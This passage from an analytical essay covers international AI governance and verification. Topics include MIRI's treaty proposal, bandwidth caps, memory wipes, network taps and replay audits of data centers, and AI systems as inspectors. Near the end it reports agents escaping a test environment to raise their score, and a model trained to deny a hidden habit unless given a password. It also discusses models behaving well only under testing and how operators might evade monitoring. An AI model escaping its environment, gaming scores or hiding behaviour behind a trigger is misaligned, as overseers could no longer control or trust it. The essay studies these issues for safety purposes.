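Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), quotes and endorses Yudkowsky's passage on weak acts but draws the opposite lesson from it, that if no single actor can safely change the course of the whole world, many actors should each do a part. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse devices shuts down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company built all of it, but what he calls a pivotal process if several states and companies built separate pieces.

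Several institutions can share the work of monitoring. Chipmakers can record their sales, cloud companies can check their customers, and national regulators can license large training runs, while an international body compares the results. Each needs only a little power over the others, and if one makes a mistake, another might catch it.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments, asking how the world dictatorship running the pulse devices would monitor every computer and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He explained that he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a vague plan only sounds less frightening. Another commenter asked what would happen if a system based in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. A false alarm could then amount to an attack on a nuclear power.

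As these questions show, sharing the work as Critch proposes doesn't remove the need for somebody to use force against a country that will not stop. Sharing does change who decides whether to use force, and it gives other institutions a chance to catch an error, which they would not have if a company acted alone. But it also gives more people the power to block a response. If six governments must all approve it and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six agree is 53%. Sharing therefore makes the scheme more legitimate but slower, and delay is harmful if the lead is short.

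*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests the term "AI defense system" instead of "pivotal act". The term leaves open whether the system is one drastic act or a permanent institution, but makes clear that alignment research must produce an AI capable enough to be useful in it. On this view, monitoring could be part of the solution, provided someone also works out how to respond to its warnings.

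### The agreement that Yudkowsky now supports

Yudkowsky has since given his own answers to most of the questions he put to Critch. His 2023 *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for shutting down advanced AI development. He thought such a large request could succeed only if policymakers understood that their own children would otherwise die. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for an international ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

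The ban proposed in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* does not depend on an aligned AI, and neither does its enforcement. Governments would gather the expensive specialized chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. States would back the rule with force, but everyone would know in advance how to avoid that force. If diplomacy failed, they would destroy a rogue data center with conventional weapons, even, in Yudkowsky's view, one in nuclear-armed North Korea. He argues that this would not require a worldwide tyranny, because governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one.

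MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would begin with the United States and China and would restrict large training runs and some research on algorithms and hardware, because progress in either makes it easier to train a dangerous model. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint would only delay the danger unless progress in both algorithms and hardware stopped. The draft is close to that exception because it tries to stop enough of both kinds of progress.

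Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that states could hold off superintelligence for some time with inspectors, chip controls and credible threats, and that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. This weakens the idea that only an act on the scale of burning all GPUs could work, but it is compatible with Yudkowsky's older argument, because a measure can be technically possible and politically out of reach. Yudkowsky has become a little more hopeful about the politics. After he told supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centers that AI built abroad would be just as dangerous, they added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect.

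He has not conceded that early aligned systems would make good enforcers, or that anyone will have one in time. In Karnofsky's scenario, the main phase of enforcement begins after a developer has a safe and powerful system. MIRI wants the agreement first, so that researchers have time to find out how to build one. The order matters because a treaty signed beforehand could supply the promised response that AI monitoring otherwise lacks. The treaty might also need AI monitoring later. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make their agreement less effective, and commenters on MIRI's announcement, *New report*, debated the complaint that the treaty has no exit plan. A tested AI inspector could help governments supervise a gradual return to development, a more modest role than replacing the treaty.

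The agreement needs more political will than it now has, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could bring rapid change. It sketches a gradual route from joint commitments and limited disclosure to shared tests of verification and then binding limits. But governments would have to give up more under this agreement than under one that lets approved developers continue. A government that would ignore an aligned AI's warning about a forbidden project is unlikely to ban its own companies' most advanced work and threaten airstrikes to enforce the ban.

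## Engineering tests of whether known data centers can be checked

MIRI's draft treaty and Karnofsky's looser scheme would both let some data centers keep running, so both need a way to check what those data centers do. Declared sites are the easiest place to start because inspectors already know where they are, who owns them and roughly how many chips they hold. Most recent engineering work is on inference-only verification, which aims to show that a site is running approved models and not training new ones.

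Engineers have tested the main methods on small equipment and found that ordinary training looks very different from ordinary inference. It is less clear whether the methods would work against a state that controls the hardware and wants to cheat, or on reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference. None of the methods needs an aligned AI, so they provide a baseline for judging what one would add.

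### Limits on bandwidth

During training, the copies of a model on different racks of chips must combine their changes to every parameter (adjustable number) after each step. During inference, each copy answers prompts independently of the other racks. A low limit on how fast data can travel between racks should therefore cripple training while barely affecting inference.

For a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, a full set of changes to the parameters takes up one terabyte. High-speed cables between racks carry about 400 GB a second, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, so exchanging one set takes 2.5 seconds. If the connection were limited to 10 MB a second, each exchange would take about 28 hours. Training needs thousands of exchanges, and 10,000 of them would take almost 32 years. Customers would notice little from this limit,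 because a rack of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second sends out only about 1.4 MB of text a second.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training runs sent between 1 and 3 GB a second between the servers, while a text model answering questions averaged about 10 kB a second, roughly 100,000 times less. Image generation came closest to causing a false alarm, peaking at 700 kB a second, below the limit of 1 MB a second that suited this equipment. The paper also tested DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone and synchronizes with the others only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. This reduced total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronization still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB a second, which triggered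 the alarm.

The test used only four chips, far fewer than a frontier data center has. The monitor also ran as software on the operator's own machines, so an operator could easily have made it report false numbers. A serious version would need a device that the operator cannot alter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with separate network processors. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the bandwidth limit, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions and check the incoming data.

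The more lasting weakness is that training may come to need less communication. Researchers have a legitimate reason to reduce it, because they want to link distant data centers. If a training step takes ten seconds, a limit of 10 MB a second slows the ordinary method by a factor of 10,000. If the savings from one published run of a 72-billion-parameter model carried over to a trillion parameters, the factor would be about ten. Nobody knows whether they would, because that run linked only 20 copies of the model and a frontier run would need thousands.

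Bandwidth limits do have the advantage of requiring very little surveillance. Inspectors learn how much data moves and never see what it contains.

### Wiping memory

Even if little data leaves a rack, the chips inside could slowly build up a new model in their memory. Inspectors could prevent this by having the operator erase all of that memory at regular intervals and then reload only approved models. But inspectors have no reason to trust the machines, so they also need proof that the operator erased everything.

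Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a trial of one solution. The verifier sends the machine a short random key, and the machine uses it to calculate enough filler data to occupy all its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A machine that had kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing filler. In the trial, a processor could do about 41,000 calculations in a millisecond, but replacing a missing piece took at least 65,536, so a cheating machine would answer too late. The wipe has to cover all the equipment at once, or data could move between devices.

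Amodo Design first tested erasure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of working memory. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and calculated that a tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes to erase, not counting the disks. The company's test drive, advertised at 4,000 MB a second, averaged about 160 MB a second once its fast cache was full. At that rate, erasing the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Drives also contain spare capacity that a computer cannot normally reach, which by one reading of Amodo Design's figures could total more than 100 TB in a full rack. Keeping the disks outside the racks would probably be simpler than erasing them.

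How often inspectors should require a wipe depends on the bandwidth limit. Each wipe takes 43 minutes, so a daily wipe would take up 3% of the machines' working time, and a wipe every two hours would take up 36%. At 10 MB a second, a one-terabyte model needs 28 hours to arrive, so a daily wipe would erase it before it had fully arrived, but a 3 GB model would arrive in five minutes. At 100 kB a second, even the 3 GB model would need more than eight hours, so a tight bandwidth limit lets inspectors wipe less often.

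### Recording traffic and replaying samples

Limits and wipes make training slow without showing what the machines are actually doing. To find that out, inspectors could use network taps, devices that copy whatever passes through a cable. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines taps with random audits:

1. Taps record the data that enters and leaves the monitored machines.
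2. A simple device turns each record into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the records.
3. Later, the verifier picks some records at random. The operator has to produce the originals, and a substitute would not match its hash.
4. A sealed computer at the site runs the approved model on the recorded prompts and compares its answers with the recorded ones.
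5. Only a result in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand leaves the sealed area.

Rival states are unlikely to trust each other's chips, so Cankaya proposes a network tap that has several simple processors from different suppliers calculate the same hashes and compares the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) designs such a tap for text that a data center streams to customers. The design limits what an operator could hide in the answers but not what someone could hide in the prompts. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the boundary of a data center would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site. The cables inside carry far more data, and tapping them would probably require a gradual rollout.

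Random sampling keeps the cost of replay low. Suppose the verifier replays one computation in 1,000. The chance that *n* illicit computations all escape is 0.999^*n*:

| Illicit computations | Chance that all escape notice |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

These odds don't depend on how many honest computations the operator also runs, so an operator who handles a billion requests a day can hide no more illicit computations than one who handles a million. A violator that stands to gain nine times what it could lose, like the great power in the earlier example, is deterred only if its chance of being caught is at least 90%. It would reach that level after about 2,300 illicit computations.

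A few thousand computations could contribute little to a large training run if the verifier limits the size of each one. If each can move at most 2 MB, then 3,000 of them can move 6 GB, while a single full exchange in the training of a trillion-parameter model moves 1,000 GB. With such a limit, a small sample is enough. The replay computer would need 0.1% of the site's computing power, or 1% if it were ten times less efficient than the machines it checks.

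These checks assume that replaying an honest computation gives the same output as the original. AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, and small differences in rounding can change a model's output. In current prototypes, about 1% of outputs can differ without being treated as suspicious. At a site with 10 million computations a day, replaying one in 1,000 would then produce about 100 innocent mismatches daily, and cheating could go unnoticed among them.

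This problem looks solvable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier who knows certain details of how the original computation ran can reproduce the results of modern inference software down to the last bit, without slowing the model. Operators could also use software that always does the calculations in the same order. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that this reduces performance by 5%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek calls the loss minimal.

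Mismatches would still occur occasionally, and a mismatch alone wouldn't show whether cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray caused it. Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation, but would deter nobody if governments could always blame a fault. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, disclosing more and more information until they find the cause.

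The sealed computer handles the operator's model and its customers' conversations, so a leak would be serious. Data can escape by unintended routes such as radio signals, and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* treats closing these routes as a condition for using taps. Shielding protects models much better than it protects ideas. If it reduced the leak to a thousand bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to get out, but a one-page description of a new training method would take less than half a minute.

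### Checking programs that nobody may read

Replay shows that a particular program produced a particular output, but the verifier must still establish that the program was performing inference. The verifier's staff can examine the code if the replay computer belongs to the verifier, though this puts the operator's secrets at some risk. If the computer belongs to the operator, the secrets are safe, but the verifier sees little more than hashes and the sizes of inputs and outputs.

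Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue that the sizes of computations can be enough to distinguish inference from frontier training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* defines a workload as compartmentalized if an operator can split it into separate computations that each have a small input, a small output and a modest amount of work. Inference naturally has this property, while frontier training necessarily lacks it. An inference request with a million tokens needs only about 2 MB of input. A training step has to start from the model's current state, which takes up 10 to 20 TB for one of the largest open models, or 5 to 10 million times as much.

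Reuter and colleagues argue that no data center could pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to evade those checks. If other researchers confirm this, the verifier would not have to recognize every future training method, which would remove one of the hardest problems for inspectors. So far the argument is theoretical, and researchers need to try to break it.

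Another way to protect secrets is to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operator could prove that an approved model produced a particular answer without showing anyone the model, so the two sides would not need a sealed computer that they both trust.

Such proofs take a great deal of compute. In a small experiment with tiny models, proving one output token took more than a million times as long as producing it. Proving only a sample of tokens reduces this burden. A data center that reserved 0.1% of its compute for proofs could prove one token in every billion. A cheater could then expect to get roughly a billion false tokens past the verifier before being caught. As plain text, that is about 2 GB, too little to matter for training. But each step also produces intermediate data, and if the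 cheater could use that too, the total might reach 30 TB, enough to exchange a full trillion-parameter model 30 times.

Some specialists think the real overhead is thousands of times higher for long conversations, because the proof has to cover everything the model has read. Others reply that it only has to cover the latest step. Programming errors in earlier proof systems have also let people prove false statements. Even so, opinion is becoming more favorable. Cankaya, who originally preferred sealed computers, has since written that he underestimated how soon such proofs could be useful.

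### Why reinforcement learning weakens the distinction

All these methods depend on training and inference being different activities, but in reinforcement learning they overlap. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a new language model, describes a typical arrangement in which a small group of servers adjusts the model while a larger group runs it to produce attempts at practice tasks. The small group regularly sends the updated model to the larger group.

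This creates an opening for a state that has some undeclared compute. It could try to produce the attempts at declared sites, where they would resemble permitted work, and make the adjustments somewhere else. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer with 5% of its compute hidden and concludes that the existing prototypes would hardly slow it down. The essay lists three stronger measures and estimates that any one of them would make training with current methods impractical:

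- accounting for more than 95% of the work that the declared machines do
- wiping memory every few minutes
- reducing the share of output that replay cannot explain to less than 0.01%

The current tools fall well short. A wipe takes 43 minutes even without the disks, and the unexplained share of output is about 1%, a hundred times too high. Exact replay could close much of that gap. The verifier doesn't need to account for every chip, because an operator that already hides 5% of its compute gains relatively little from secretly using another 5% at declared sites. According to a later addition to the essay, the measures now seem feasible at short notice, and prototypes of some were expected within months.

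According to the essay, such measures should work for at least a year, because developers would need that long to invent training methods that work around them. That estimate does not hold if AI systems are already doing most of the research. The checks would then have to keep up with methods that no person has seen before, which is one of the better reasons for the verifier to use an aligned AI.

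Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, observes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the effects of the growing use of inference depend crucially on whether it serves customers or feeds a training program inside the company. A meter that only labels work as training or inference would not show which of these is happening, so the verifier also needs to know where the outputs go.

### Allowing some training to continue

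Inference-only checks suit a complete pause on training. An agreement that distinguishes authorized from unauthorized runs needs more, because inspectors have to confirm that an approved run stays within its limits. Lui (2026) warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only checks in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*. She accepts that these checks have some use and that verifying training is probably harder. But if governments can verify only a pause, they may have to choose between banning all training and leaving it unchecked.

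A verifier could check training by repeating parts of the run and testing whether the whole record makes sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, suggests several tests, such as whether the model's performance improves along the usual curve and whether the model best remembers the data it saw most recently. These tests matter because a false record might contain only a few inconsistencies, which random samples would probably miss. In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could also verify training. The designers of one such system estimate that a usable first version would take about 36 months to build and would slow training by less than 10%. Earlier systems handled only inference or light adjustments, on models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

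### How close the tools are to use

The two most thorough overviews, both from July 2025, broadly agree on what is possible but differ in emphasis. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics but still finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Checking AI development and use in data centers appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, including building and installing special-purpose verification devices.

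Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A violator that defeated one layer could still be caught by another. But most of the necessary technology did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested. The two overviews are compatible, because "within a few years" assumes a construction program that no government had started.

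The experiments of 2026 have made the optimistic view more credible. Exact replay was a serious worry when the overviews appeared, but it now seems close to solved. Memory wipes, once only a proposal, have now been timed, and bandwidth limits have passed a first test. But nobody has combined these methods at a working frontier site and paid a skilled team to defeat them. Cankaya thinks a system should cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors, and should take weeks or months to install. *Beyond Training* (2026) says companies could adopt one chip-based alternative, secure areas that certify which program is running, within two to three years, though rival states would have to trust whoever made the chips.

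*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, concludes that governments would have to rely heavily on low-tech methods if they needed an agreement sooner. Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centers apart from other data centers and military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay off. Better tools would let governments turn them back on, and a government gives up much less in an agreement if its data centers can keep serving customers.

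### Compute allocation disclosures

A weaker measure could start earlier. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let independent auditors check the figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every plan for slowing AI needs something like this, because any restriction fails if a company can ignore it on machines that nobody counts.

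*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who started it, which model it used and how long it ran. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company converts compute from different chips into a common unit. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not make its models more capable. An outside auditor checks the result. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research that improves its models and 19% on serving customers. Under a restriction, the research share could fall to about 20%, with much of the difference going to customers and safety work.

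This deals with reinforcement learning more directly than a network tap can, because the logs show whether a job's output feeds into training. It also covers small experiments that improve algorithms, which Lifland considers important. If a rule only delays large runs while research continues, better methods accumulate unused. They could then cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes, or spread to other countries before it does.

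This approach requires much more trust in the company, which writes the logs itself. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic version would not withstand the pressure that a real slowdown would create. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If this means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15% for research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reports. That error may be acceptable for a first rule, but the extra compute would matter to a company in a close race.

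In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough and would use the year to set up something more durable.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board also says that verifiers could check, now or soon, how compute is divided between training and inference. But audited totals work best inside one country, where directors face penalties for false statements and employees can report false statements. Cankaya expects such totals to be too coarse for use between rival governments, because verifiers can learn little from them about whether a state follows more specific rules, such as running only approved models.

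## Trials of AI as analyst and inspector

Bandwidth limits, replay and audited totals need no advanced AI, but they don't cover work that takes judgment, such as finding undeclared sites and deciding what a piece of secret code is for. AI may have two advantages over human staff in this work, since it can read far more and people can erase its memory afterwards. Inspectorates have already measured how much reading AI can take over. There is a good argument for using AI inspectors whose memory can be erased, but there have been very few trials.

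### Reading images and records

The best measurement of AI as an inspector comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks that civilian nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Cameras film European nuclear plants between inspections, and inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear authority, must review thousands of hours of footage. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new AI tool cuts the number of events that people must review over six months from 700 to 11 (98%) and still finds everything that matters. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026), Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues explain that inspectors train a small classifier for each camera and area of interest, on top of a general vision model. The researchers tested the tool at the inspectorates that will use it.

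The saving is large, but the conditions are favorable. The operator has agreed to the cameras, normal activity is repetitive, and a person judges each of the 11 events. Footage from well-run plants presumably contains few real diversions, so such a test is weak evidence of how the tool would perform against an operator who was trying to fool it.

Searching for undeclared sites is harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses AI to compare satellite images and scientific publications with what states have declared, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The laboratory warns that the method needs large, unbiased datasets and that AI can produce fake information, including altered satellite images. Allison and Herzog (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that intelligence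 agencies use similar software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records.

Researchers have tried parts of this on data centers and construction sites. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) locates AI data centers with a language-model corpus that combines company filings, sustainability reports, energy databases, planning documents and satellite images. Most of these sources depend on owners publishing information, which a covert project would avoid, so the map is most useful for ruling out known sites. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) applies a model to series of satellite images to identify the type of building and how far construction has progressed. That would help with a large data center, which takes many months to build, but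 someone must locate the construction site first.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat through cooling towers or large chillers. Analysts can look for this equipment in satellite images without anyone's permission, but the signature weakens as sites shrink towards 100 H100-equivalents. Electricity records offer another clue, because data centers draw high, steady power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. If utilities handed over their records, an AI system could screen every large electricity account in a country for this pattern, though some factories would match it too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements to stronger methods.

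AI research leaves even fewer traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centers are the only research inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests copying the IAEA's systematic reading of the open scientific literature, which AI should be very good at. This reading would catch people who continue forbidden research and publish clues to it.

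### What a flagged site is worth

Suppose an AI system screens 1,000 sites, one of which hosts an unauthorized training run. The system flags a site with such a run 90% of the time and a site without one 1% of the time. On average, it flags 0.9 sites with an unauthorized run and about 10 without, so a flagged site has about an 8% chance (0.9 ÷ 10.9) of hosting one.

No government should punish anyone on those odds, but 11 sites are few enough for inspectors to visit. If the inspectors have the same error rates as the AI, and their errors are unrelated to its errors, a site that fails both checks is guilty 89% of the time. However, a guilty site now has two chances to escape detection, so the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%.

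Unrelated errors are hard to achieve. Perhaps the AI flagged the innocent sites because they hold secret but permitted military work, and the same secrecy leads inspectors to suspect half of them. Only 14% of the sites that fail both checks would then be guilty. The follow-up therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as a count of the chips in the building, because another look at the same satellite images would add almost nothing.

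So the AI analyst saves 989 visits, but this is valuable only to someone with the right to make the other 11. Even a mediocre screening system could be very useful against a signatory state that has accepted inspections. If the state is outside the agreement, other governments would know only that a flagged site had about an 8% chance of hosting an unauthorized run, unless their intelligence services found independent evidence. If the system ran monthly and made new errors each time, it would also flag innocent sites about 120 times a year.

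### The American proposal on biological weapons

The United States has proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development of biological weapons but has no verification system. It had refused to support a verification plan in 2001, but in September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel considers the speech more valuable as a political signal than as a technical plan. Experts disagree about how much AI could help, but none expects it to solve the verification problem alone.

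The proposal has led to little so far. Fluegel found no further action by early December 2025. On December 15 the United States held a side event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave a speech. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion topic. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, found many aspects of the proposal unresolved. The State Department organized another side event, with industry experts, in February 2026 (listed in the program by UNODA, the UN disarmament office).

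By late August, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a report about strengthening the convention, including almost all the text on what future talks about verification might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reviews the status of each topic but does not mention an AI verification system. American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification during the same session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The last session begins on December 7.

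A usable system would probably be modest. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests a one-year voluntary pilot in which AI compares states' annual reports with publications, patents and purchases. It might flag a laboratory that has suddenly stopped publishing. People would then ask the state about it rather than treat the AI's output as a verdict.

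The main obstacle is limited access to data. In 2025, 113 states submitted reports, but 74 kept theirs restricted. An AI that reads only public reports would examine the 39 most open states more closely than any others. AI analysis of data centers would have the same bias, since American companies publish filings and building plans that a secretive government would not release.

### An inspector that can forget

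One argument for using an AI inspector is that human inspectors remember what they read. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, observes that code can be built to keep and transmit only what the job requires, and that both sides can examine every byte of it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) analyzes how parties could make better deals if one of them could credibly forget. Credible forgetting is a realistic possibility for artificial agents, though only a thought experiment for people.

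An inspection could work like this:

1. Both sides choose a model and a set of instructions, and record a fingerprint of the files.
2. They load a copy onto a computer in a sealed room that both of them guard.
3. The operator brings in its code and logs. The AI reads them, runs tests and follows up whatever looks odd.
4. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room, as in the sealed computer that Cankaya proposes for replaying samples.
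5. The two sides erase the machine. The next inspection starts from the original files.

An inspectorate can make its AI forget a site's secrets without relying on the AI's good intentions. A model's parameters stay the same during inference, so the secrets exist only in the computer's working memory and in notes that the AI has written. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) planted 71 secrets in conversations with AI agents that keep a long-term memory, and the larger model it tested copied 60 of them word for word into its notes. Deleting the original conversations would leave those copies behind, but deleting everything the model had derived from the conversations stopped the leak. An inspectorate could erase everything, but its AI would then never learn from experience or notice that two sites had given the same odd excuse.

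The answer must also be short. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts contain 1,000 bits, about as much as one long sentence, so even a treacherous inspector could leak very little. Baker and colleagues describe a looser version that also lets the inspector release a fixed amount of extra information, such as which part of a declaration deserves a closer look.

The two sides therefore need different kinds of trust. The owner of the secrets can rely mostly on the walls, the short answer and the erasure, even if it distrusts the AI. But the value of the verdict depends on the model's parameters, or weights. The verifier has to believe that the AI would report a violation, and the operator has to believe that it would not invent one. Harack's assurance that people can examine code byte by byte covers the software around the model, but not the model itself, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody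 can read as a program. A cryptographic commitment, explained in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), can show that the model in the room is the one both sides examined earlier, but not that the examination was good enough.

Baker and colleagues compare AI auditors with fixed tests and human auditors. Fixed tests are predictable, but somebody has to foresee everything worth testing. Human auditors can change course when they find something, but they can leak what they learn. AI auditors could also change course, without retaining what they learned afterward. They say this may become feasible, but that as of July 2025 it was unclear when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough. They also expect logistical and cybersecurity problems, and they planned their own system on the cautious assumption that neither human nor AI auditors would be available. Scher and Thiergart, in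 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly think that a mutually trusted AI would be very useful for checking complex properties of a model, given favorable developments in AI.

Capabilities have risen quickly since then, so reliability and trust are now the larger doubts. The closest trial that Harack reports is a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization, without revealing the data. This tested the secure environment more than the inspector, because the program did not have to investigate anything. It also relied on confidential computing, a security feature of commercial chips. Harack considers that good enough at first for protecting commercial secrets, but he would not rely on it against the United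 States or China. For state secrets he favors a neutral data center that both sides oversee.

### Research on the tools themselves

An aligned AI could also speed up the engineering that verification still needs. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025, and that one of the main approaches had attracted $4.1 million in grants in 2024. A few thousand capable AI agents would greatly expand this small field.

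One suitable task is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or chip design does exactly what its specification requires. This takes a lot of skilled labor, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the cost. A small, simple program can check a finished proof, so neither side has to trust the AI that found it, an advantage that Baker and colleagues do not stress. AI could also attack prototypes to find their weaknesses before a hostile state does.

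AI would speed up manufacturing and diplomacy far less than design and software. A 36-month program might spend half its time on design and software and half on making devices, installing them and negotiating access. If AI did the first half ten times as fast, the program would still take about 20 months. Installation could be a large job, because the most precise designs may need a sensor for every AI chip, and Nvidia was expected to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024 alone.

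### Detecting lies

Inspectors can also learn a lot by asking people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes interviews with researchers who might have continued forbidden work. A dependable lie detector would make these interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues say existing technology is not reliable enough. They decline to recommend better detectors because governments could abuse them. AI therefore has little to add to interviews for now.

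Automation may also leave fewer people to interview. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. With a staff of 20 and AI agents doing the rest of the work, it would be 18%.

Inspectors might then question the AI agents that did the work. They could put the same question to thousands of fresh copies and look for contradictions, which nobody can do with a person. They could also use a probe, a simple program that checks a model's internal activity for patterns that accompany lying. The research organization FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that probes are more promising than having another AI read the answers. A model may deny a secret goal so consistently that its answers never reveal it. FAR.AI built a harmless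 example, a model that habitually used the word "incidentally" in replies about physics and convincingly denied the habit unless the questioner supplied a password.

Simple probes have worked well so far, but FAR.AI says researchers have barely studied whether a probe trained on one kind of lie detects another. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, so inspectors could use it only if the operator already cooperates.

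### Whether rivals could trust the inspector

All of this assumes that the AI is aligned, but two rival governments sharing an AI inspector would want different things from it. The inspector would have to follow the agreed rules without favoring either government, and both governments would have to believe that it does.

The companies' experience in 2026 does not yet support such confidence. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment were trying to get a better score. An AI inspector would also work in a locked environment, and success at its task would be easy to confuse with a high score, such as the number of violations it finds. FAR.AI argues that it is very difficult to envision a path to high confidence in a model's alignment without effective lie detection, because the model could behave well only during tests. It cites an Anthropic exercise in which several teams looked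 for a fault hidden in a model, and the team that could only talk to the model failed to find it.

Nuclear inspectors can settle many disputes with physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent. Research into the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

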